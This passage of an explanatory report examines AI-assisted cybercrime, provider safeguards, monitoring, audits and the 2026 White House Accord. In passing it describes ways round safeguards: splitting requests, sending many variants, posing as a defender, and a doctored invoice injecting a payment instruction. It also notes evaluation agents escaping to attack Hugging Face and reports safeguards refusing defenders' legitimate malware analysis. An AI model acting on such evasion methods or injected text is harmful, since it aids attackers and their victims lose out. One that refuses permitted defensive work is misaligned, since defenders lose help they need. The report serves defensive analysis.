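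The members' messages show alarm but don't show that they gave up, though Microsoft describes their reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The company said at the time that it was preparing criminal referrals, which are requests for the authorities to investigate. Its later list of cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions seized domains for this network but no arrests. A company also sues over harm to itself. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the suit as a trademark case, and the celebrities in the images were not the plaintiffs. A court in Virginia can order a website's seizure if the company that hosts or registers it is within the court's reach, but has no practical way to collect damages from someone in Iran who refuses to pay.

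Criminal cases sometimes follow. In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 domains belonging to RaccoonO365, which sold ready-made kits for stealing passwords and had recently added an AI-powered product. Arrests in Nigeria followed in December. The only prison sentences Microsoft reports from its recent suits went to members of Fake ONNX, a similar business that Microsoft does not describe as using AI. Microsoft seized that group's domains in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years fifteen months later, in February 2026. If that delay is typical, many cases from 2026 are too recent to have produced a conviction.

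The most detailed criminal case involving AI comes from South Korea. Yonhap's *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data and other records from over 90 organisations, and of demanding 360 million won ($272,000) in total from 38 of them. Police say the group used AI tools against 60 of its targets. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the alleged ringleader broke into those 60 in 44 days after adopting a coding agent and ARTEX, while the group had taken about a year to break into the other thirty or so.

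ARTEX appears both in a case that led to arrests and in the bank attacks, for which investigators had only a possible suspect. Seoul police could reach the members of the alleged ring, while the bank attacker may be in China. Extortion also leaves traces unrelated to AI, because the criminals have to contact their victims and give them a way to pay.

A teenager in Japan faces charges over an attack on a video service run by Bandai Namco Filmworks, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). With the Nigerian arrests, that makes three documented criminal cases from 2025 and 2026 that involved AI in some way.

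| Case | Reported part played by AI | Furthest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| RaccoonO365, Nigeria, December 2025 | The business sold an AI-powered product | Arrests |
| Bandai Namco Filmworks, Japan, July 2026 | The suspect allegedly developed the attack software with ChatGPT | Charges of obstructing business |
| Data theft ring, South Korea, October 2026 | The group allegedly used AI tools against 60 organisations | Alleged ringleader in custody and referred to prosecutors |

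Three is a minimum, and no reliable total exists. Prosecutors charge people with extortion, unauthorised access or obstructing a business, whatever software they used, so searching court records by offence would not pick out the AI cases. The total also depends on how much AI must have contributed for a case to count. In South Korea, AI allegedly did much of the work, whereas the people arrested in Nigeria may have had little to do with the AI product. Including prosecutions for making sexual images of children with AI would increase the total considerably.

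By comparison, Anthropic's year-long study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 banned accounts. Even if the true number of prosecutions were 30 rather than three, bans would still far outnumber them. These figures don't give a prosecution rate, however, because one person can hold many accounts, many users had only prepared an attack, and some investigations are secret.

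## How can providers detect, record and stop misuse?

A provider can check who its customers are, limit what they may do, monitor how they use its models, investigate and close suspicious accounts, warn victims and share what it has learned. Each step misses a different kind of misuser. Misusers are so rare among a large provider's customers that even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. A provider therefore needs much better evidence to ban a customer or report them to the police than to refuse a single request.

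### Admitting a customer

Providers ask most new customers for little more than contact details and a payment method. They check more closely when someone wants a model's full help with hacking, because security professionals ask for many of the same things as criminals. An individual who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has to show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, requires individual applicants to register a hardware security key, a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy.

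These checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts in invented names, as the Chinese proxy services did. They don't reveal what a person intends, and they don't help if somebody else takes over the account afterwards. They might not stop GTG-50020, the attacker who hijacked other people's verified sessions. They might also miss a North Korean IT worker with a job at an approved company, although Anthropic's two higher tiers require employers to run background checks.

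Both companies therefore also set rules for how approved customers log in. Anthropic's lowest tier accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys. Customers' software will then have to prove which system it is running on to obtain short-lived credentials. Under the seven-day limit, the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one stolen key for about three weeks could have used it for a week at most, and would have had to steal its replacement to continue. Applicants vouch for most of these precautions themselves, so the value of the precautions depends partly on whether anyone outside checks them.

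### Setting what each customer may do

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos is only for users the company has approved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that if a safeguard flags a question to Fable about hacking, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. Safeguards interrupt approved customers less often, depending on their tier.

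| Access | Who can get it | Security work it is meant for | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, general use | Any paying customer | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | None |
| Mythos, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default |
| Mythos, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 |
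| Mythos, Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | 25 |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. A company whose own staff test its systems by attacking them must document its security programme, name the testing team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier.

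Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic does not yet approve products whose users can give the model their own instructions. This makes it harder for a reseller to pass access to customers the provider cannot see. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

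People seeking to misuse AI can still try to persuade the general model to help. According to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, attackers in recent breaches deceived models by claiming to do legitimate defensive work. Tiered access makes such a claim less useful because the general model can send the user to the application form instead of judging whether the claim is true.

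### OpenAI's trusted defenders

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Its two tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from some GPT-6 models, but they need Red to get fewer from Astra. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone would not be enough to use it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

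In August 2026 several Blue members lost their access without warning. Three describe the loss in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. One had used the programme for more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical fault and told this user to apply again, but the new check found the user ineligible. They could not restore the earlier approval. Another member exchanged more than twenty messages with support and never learned the reason.

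OpenAI says it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The company apologizes and writes, "This was our error." The wording suggests that the faulty process may have approved people without a proper check, in which case some of the later refusals could be correct. Members have no way to find out whether theirs was, because support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a decision. Staff also cannot override a decision.

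### Monitoring use

Providers can recognise some misuse from a single request. Anthropic's most capable models automatically block attempts to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk, according to Guru and colleagues. But an attacker can divide the work into requests that are not suspicious by themselves, such as asking in one session for a program that finds files, in another for one that compresses them, and in a third for one that uploads them.

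Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can see the requests together. Anthropic therefore began in June 2026 to keep all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for many business customers whose data it had not previously stored. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. An attacker may still escape detection by leaving five weeks between stages or by dividing the work among several providers.

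Providers also struggle to know what to look for, since the most dangerous users often look ordinary. Guru and colleagues found that the best single sign of high risk was lateral movement inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Anthropic calculated the scores from the same activity, so part of this link may come from the scoring method. An alarm for lateral movement alone would have missed more than 93% of the accounts.

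Keeping data also creates risks. A security researcher's sessions may describe flaws that nobody has fixed, which makes the provider's archive worth stealing. Researchers also worry about what else the provider will do with their work. Johnson reports that in the autumn OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. After protests, the company's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

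Banks and other regulated firms often cannot let a supplier keep their data. Anthropic is developing a system for them that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software looks for signs of serious misuse and sends any alert to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to find people to deal with the alerts. OpenAI's version sends the company a narrowly defined signal without the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

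The better design depends on who is misusing the system. If a thief is using the kitchen equipment wholesaler's key, the wholesaler should get the alert, because it can cancel the key and check its own systems. If the wholesaler's owner is running a fraud, an alert to the wholesaler would warn the suspect. Alerting OpenAI instead would at least let it know that something was wrong, though it would have little to investigate without the prompts.

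### Ninety real alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. Its detector flags 90% of the misusers' accounts and 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misusers | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other accounts | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

The share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

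Eleven out of every twelve customers the detector flags have done nothing wrong. It rarely flags an innocent account, but innocent accounts outnumber misusers ten thousand to one, so most of its alarms are false. If there were 1,000 misusers instead of 100, 47% of flagged customers would be misusers. Providers can therefore get more reliable alarms by concentrating on groups in which misuse is more common, such as accounts that share a payment card with a banned account.

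On these figures, automatic bans would cut off about a thousand innocent customers to stop ninety misusers, and some of those innocent customers would lose software their business runs on. Automatic reports to the police would be worse, because officers would have to find the ninety misusers among 1,090 files, most of them containing the private conversations of people who had committed no crime.

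A second check by human investigators helps a lot. If they recognise 90% of the real misusers and clear 99% of the innocent customers, 81 misusers and about 10 innocent customers remain, so 89% of those still flagged are misusers. At an hour per case, the work would take one person about 27 weeks. The calculation assumes that the investigators don't make the same mistakes as the detector, which is optimistic, because a professional security tester's transcript can look like an attacker's to both. The tester has permission from the system's owner, but the transcript may not show that.

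Providers can accept more mistakes when their response to suspected misuse is mild. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes flagged harmless requests, and that they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so it is not an error rate. A million sessions could therefore include almost 50,000 interventions, which would be intolerable if each one closed an account. In most cases, though, the user got an answer from a weaker model.

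### Reconstructing what an agent did

Once an alarm proves real, investigators have to work out what happened. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 log entries after the July 2026 intrusion. But it still didn't know which language model had attacked it, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Its logs showed what the agent had done to its systems, but the agent's instructions were in OpenAI's records.

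A usable record has to answer four questions. For the doctored invoice that led the wholesaler's assistant to pay a stranger, the entries might look like this:

| Question | What to record | What investigators could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credential? | The employee's login, the API key and the payment credential | Whether an employee, an intruder or a key thief started the task |
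| Which instruction? | The employee's request and the invoice's full text, each marked with its source | Whether the employee or the hidden line asked for the new bank details |
| Which tool call? | The tool, amount, account number and time | Whether the model asked for this payment or a fault in the software changed it |
| What result? | The payment company's confirmation and reference number | Whether the money left |

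The wholesaler, the provider and the payment company each hold part of this record, so they need a shared reference number for the task. Without one, investigators have to match entries by time, which is difficult when an agent makes many calls a minute. For large jobs, the record also has to show which agent instructed which, because all the agents may use the same API key. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of a task for a lead agent.

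A full record of an agent's activity is intrusive because it includes whatever mail and documents the agent read. To limit the intrusion, a provider can keep credentials, tool calls and results for a long time but the full text only briefly. It can also restrict who can open the full text. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, for example after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

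### Identifying agents and cloud customers

Agent identifiers would help a victim find the provider that holds the rest of the record. When the wholesaler's assistant visits the courier's booking site, it could present a digitally signed tag containing the provider's name and a reference number for the account. The site would check the signature and store the tag. If bookings later disappeared, the courier could send the number to the provider, which would look up the customer. The courier would not learn the customer's name unless the provider or a court decided to release it.

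The tag identifying an agent would have to come from the software or network that carries its requests, because providers cannot rely on an agent that breaks out of its test environment to identify itself. Requests made with a stolen key would still carry a tag in the victim's name, and a model on a private computer could send requests without one. Websites could refuse visitors without tags, but that would turn away many people who value their anonymity.

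Cloud companies could identify some of the people who avoid AI providers, because the largest open-weight models need powerful chips that most users have to rent. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. A cloud company knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but it normally cannot see what a customer's model writes, so it would rarely notice misuse itself. Police could use its records to trace a server after an attack. Anyone who rented from a foreign company, went through a reseller or owned suitable hardware would escape the check.

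### Bans, warnings and shared findings

Before closing an account, the provider needs to know whether the owner misused it or had a key stolen. To warn the people under attack, it needs to know which organisation is the target and how the attacker is getting in, but not who the attacker is. If a warning is mistaken, the recipient loses only some time checking its logs, so a provider can reasonably send one on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, whether or not the law requires it to. The target's name often appears in transcripts of a live break-in. There may be nobody to warn when a customer only writes malware, as most of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts did, because the customer may not have chosen a victim yet.

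Sharing findings helps providers stop people who move between services or use several at once. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operation helped in this way. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company shares its findings with governments, specialist partners and the public when relevant. Much of what it shares is technical traces and descriptions of methods, which other companies can look for without receiving anyone's conversations.

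Sharing names or account details is riskier. If the provider in the example sent its 1,090 unchecked alarms to its competitors and they acted on them, about a thousand innocent customers could lose access to every major model at once. The sender of a tip should say how strong the evidence is, and the company that receives it should check its own records before acting.

### The cost to defenders

Safeguards also block people who are trying to stop attacks. When Hugging Face's security team asked a leading American model to help analyse the intrusion, the model's safeguards interfered. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need tools that will examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but others describe the same problem.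 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates, and Bianco argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that restrictive models slow down incident response while attackers face no such limits.

Some defenders are moving away from the large providers. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes security companies combining several models and running open-weight ones themselves. When a company leaves, the provider can no longer monitor its legitimate traffic, and the company's demand supports the development of models that no provider monitors.

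Whether the safeguards' benefits outweigh this drawback depends on how far open-weight models lag behind safeguarded ones. Shortly after the release of the open-weight Kimi 2.7 Code, Lawfare judged that such models sped up expert hackers' work but could not run whole campaigns on request. By July, Forlini was citing reports that GLM 5.2 matched two recent American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A lead of a few months still gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with an unrestricted model, but it does little to stop attackers for whom an older model is good enough.

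Trusted access reduces the burden on defenders only if they enrol before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, but the attackers in one of its cases took over a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that applies only once an emergency has begun will probably need an open-weight model to respond.

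## What can an independent audit establish?

Most of what outsiders know about an AI company's safeguards comes from the company itself. Customers cannot check, for example, that only approved reviewers open the conversations Anthropic retains, or that its log records each access. An independent auditor could, but only with the right kind of examination. People use "audit" for anything from a one-second scan of some code to several years of access to a company's staff and files.

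| Examination | What the examiner looks at | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code scan | Program text and configuration files | Known kinds of flaw and where they are | Whether a model will obey planted text |
| Model test | Outputs for chosen inputs | That the model can do something harmful, or that a safeguard failed | That no other input would succeed |
| Check of security controls | Access rights, logs, network and building security | Whether the company restricts and records access as it says | Whether the model is safe to release |
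| Audit of safety claims and decisions | The evidence behind a claim and the records of who decided what | Whether the evidence supports the claim and the company followed its own rules | Whatever the company managed to hide |

A scan of Anthropic's code might confirm that its software writes to the access log, while testing the model would reveal nothing about the log. Someone checking security controls could compare who has access with the list of approved reviewers, and try to open a conversation without approval. Someone auditing decisions would also ask who approves the reviewers and how often managers have made exceptions.

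### Scanning an agent's code

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present a free scanner for agents written in the programming language Python. If the wholesaler's assistant had a tool for looking up orders, the scanner would examine it like this:

1. It finds the functions that the model can call as tools, which programmers label in the code.
2. It treats each tool's inputs as untrusted, since the model may have copied them from a stranger's email.
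3. It traces where those inputs go inside the function.
4. If one reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command, the scanner reports a flaw and a confidence score.

The scanner also searches for exposed passwords and API keys, programs with excessive permissions, and unsafe settings in the files that connect an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this.

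Zhang and colleagues tested the Agent Audit scanner on 22 code samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them (95%) and raised six false alarms, so 87% of its reports were correct. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 vulnerabilities with no false alarms. The published results for Bandit add up to only 37 vulnerabilities, so its reported detection rate of 29.7% isn't directly comparable with the others. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines in 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough to run it after every change to a program.

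The same researchers built the scanner and the test, however, so the scanner's rules may suit these samples better than other people's code. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in MCP settings, which Semgrep doesn't check. A harder test would use flaws that someone else collected after the rules were final.

The scoring can also hide real flaws. The scanner gives a flaw in a tool an initial confidence of 0.90, then multiplies this by 0.2 if the code seems to clean the input first. The result, 0.18, is below the 0.30 threshold for showing a finding. But one of the steps that the scanner counts as cleaning only checks the input's type, and an attacker's text passes a check for text.

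The scanner does not follow a value from one function into another, and it searches code in other programming languages only for simple patterns. It would probably miss the recurring mistake in OpenClaw's message adapters, which let strangers in if they adopted a permitted person's display name. Comparing two names is not a dangerous operation, and a reader would see the problem only if they knew that users can change their display names. The scanner can flag a place where a program puts outside text into the model's instructions, but it does not test what the model does with that text.

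### Auditing a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader examination. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards may come from the developer's own policies, regulations or good industry practice. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information.

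"Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The proposal applies to developers that keep their models' parameters private, so it does not cover deployers such as the wholesaler and only partly covers open-weight models. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

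Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a version with wider permissions. It may relax a filter the week after the audit. Its customer interface may be secure while the model's parameters are stored on a poorly protected server. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI evaluation, which an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

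The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. Each level includes the access given at the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Duration | Access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
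| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals and training data of all models; any system, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
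| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering across all computing equipment; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations in which even a determined and well-funded company must not be able to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

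They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

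The paper considers a review by the testing organisation METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. It acknowledges that some other fields would not call such limited work an audit. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or for a company that insures against AI risks, and these employers would gain business from more auditing.

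Other evidence also supports examining a company's decisions. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests lacked appropriate security checks. Questioning the model would not have revealed this, but an auditor who could read the emails and interview the staff might have discovered it before the break-in.

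### What 300 clean tests prove

Even a long series of successful tests leaves room for many failures. Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of requests. As with repeated injection attempts, the chance that it holds in all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

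(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If auditors run 300 tests and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 clean tests in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. For large numbers of tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this bound.

| Tests, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million requests |
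|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and are a random sample of the requests the system will receive in use. Rewordings of one scenario are not independent. An auditor could come close to a random sample by drawing at random from a provider's logs, as long as customers keep making the same sorts of requests.

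An attacker's requests are not a random sample, because the attacker is looking for ones that work. Suppose that one request in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. An auditor who draws 300 requests at random has a 0.3% chance of including such a request. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and may succeed nearly every time. The auditor's bound of 1% would be correct for ordinary customers but would not apply to this attacker. Similarly, MetaSecAlign resisted nearly all the injection attacks on a standard list but very few adaptive ones.

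The test result also applies only to the system as it was when it was tested. A new tool, a looser filter or an updated model can change the failure rate afterward, and the tests may not be repeated. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also train the model to pass the test.

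Security firms have long dealt with hostile inputs through penetration testing, in which a client pays experts to try to break into its systems. The testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones, and the client fixes what they find. If they find nothing, they can't give a failure rate, but they can usefully report how many experts tried, for how long and with what access. For example, "Four specialists who could read the filter's code failed to get past it in three weeks" gives a customer some idea of the effort an attack would take.

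### Letting outsiders in

AI developers have a narrower idea of outside scrutiny than Brundage and colleagues. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three jobs for an outside assessor. The first, confirmation, is checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by rerunning a test in which the model came close to a danger threshold. The second, robustness, is applying the assessor's own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. The third, supplementation, is providing specialists or extra staff that the developer lacks.

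An assessor who supplements the developer's tests can improve them, but is then helping to do the work rather than checking it. The developer also decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The Frontier Model Forum's advice doesn't cover broader auditing or compliance with regulations, so a company could follow all of it and never show an outsider how its managers handled warnings from staff. Some of this caution is reasonable, because in 2025 few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare.

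Access is risky for the developer as well. An auditor who can read a model's parameters could copy them, and a thief could steal the auditor's password. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report the proposals of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed. It distinguishes three levels of access:

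- black-box access, in which evaluators send requests and see only the outputs;
- grey-box access, in which they see some of the model's internal workings and may be able to adjust it;
- white-box access, in which they can examine everything, including the parameters and training data.

The taskforce names seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. A matrix rates the severity of each risk under each type of access, from simple queries to control of the computing equipment, so a developer can choose precautions that suit the examination instead of refusing access altogether. The precautions follow familiar principles such as least privilege and time limits, and Hurel and colleagues assign each one to the developer,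 the evaluator or both. They also want the industry to agree on names for levels of access, adopt common standards for securing that access, and revise both as threats change.

Other industries already let outsiders see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest lending monitored computers to auditors or having them work on the company's premises. A secure test environment should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that the developer can't prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

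Evaluators need checking too. The organisations that Hurel and colleagues give as examples include Irregular, the contractor whose setup error gave agents under test internet access in 2026. Every outside tester is another organisation that can make such a mistake with a powerful model.

### Who pays, who chooses and who reads the report

Auditors can fail when they depend on the companies they examine. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and approved accounts that hid large debts until Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors are especially vulnerable when most of their revenue comes from a few large clients. That will be hard to avoid in frontier AI, which has only a handful of large developers. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit, but not at the lower levels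 they recommend for now.

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Developers usually grant auditors deep access through confidential contracts written for each case, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms. An independent body could go further and assign auditors itself, which would remove their incentive to please a client in order to be rehired.

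The public will rarely see a full report, because a description of a weak safeguard would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The summary should state the audit's scope and level of assurance, or readers may mistake a three-week test for a guarantee that the system is secure.

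The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 could leave a similar gap, because they can detect mistakes but are unlikely to detect deception.

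An auditor who makes a careless error may not have to compensate the people who relied on the report. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had used its accounts to decide whether to buy shares. A hospital that chose a model because of a favourable audit could have similar difficulty claiming compensation under English law, unless the auditor had accepted responsibility to the hospital. A bad audit would do more damage if lawmakers gave companies immunity from some lawsuits in exchange for being audited.

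Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, provided it leaves no gap in liability. The few qualified organisations might refuse the work without any protection, but an auditor with too much would lose little by approving everything.

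### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should have four layers of protection:

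1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

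The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
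|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, had an independent board committee check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to judge them against. They also appear to have a large say in those standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the six plan to launch by early 2027 a standards body without government oversight. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing needs meaningful standards, and that governments should set the minimum and penalise negligent audits. An auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its own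 standards even if those standards are too low to prevent another break-in.

It is also unclear how thorough the audits will be. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". That could mean years of continuous access or a few weeks of queries to one model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company chooses its auditors, who report to a committee of its own board, so customers and victims would learn the results only if someone published them.

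As of early December 2026, the first deadlines had not arrived, and none of the six companies appeared to have publicly named the auditor it would hire under the accord.

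## Are developers and deployers liable for misuse by others?

An audit can show that a safeguard is weak, but it doesn't compensate the people harmed as a result. They usually have to sue, and because the criminal who misused the AI is often out of reach, they may sue the company that developed the AI or built it into a product.

Business leaders disagree about whether AI developers should pay for attacks carried out with their models. Several discussed the question in December 2026 at Reuters NEXT, a conference in New York, after AI-assisted hackers had broken into more than 100 companies' websites in a few weeks. According to CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), the chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz said that the people who create AI models should bear more responsibility, but was unsure who should ultimately pay for an attack. The chief executive of the delivery company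 UPS said that businesses also have a duty to protect their own data, and that the AI laboratories' share of the responsibility should depend on the case. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports that Google's representative compared the question to whether computer makers are responsible for crimes people commit with their machines.

### A retailer sues the developer

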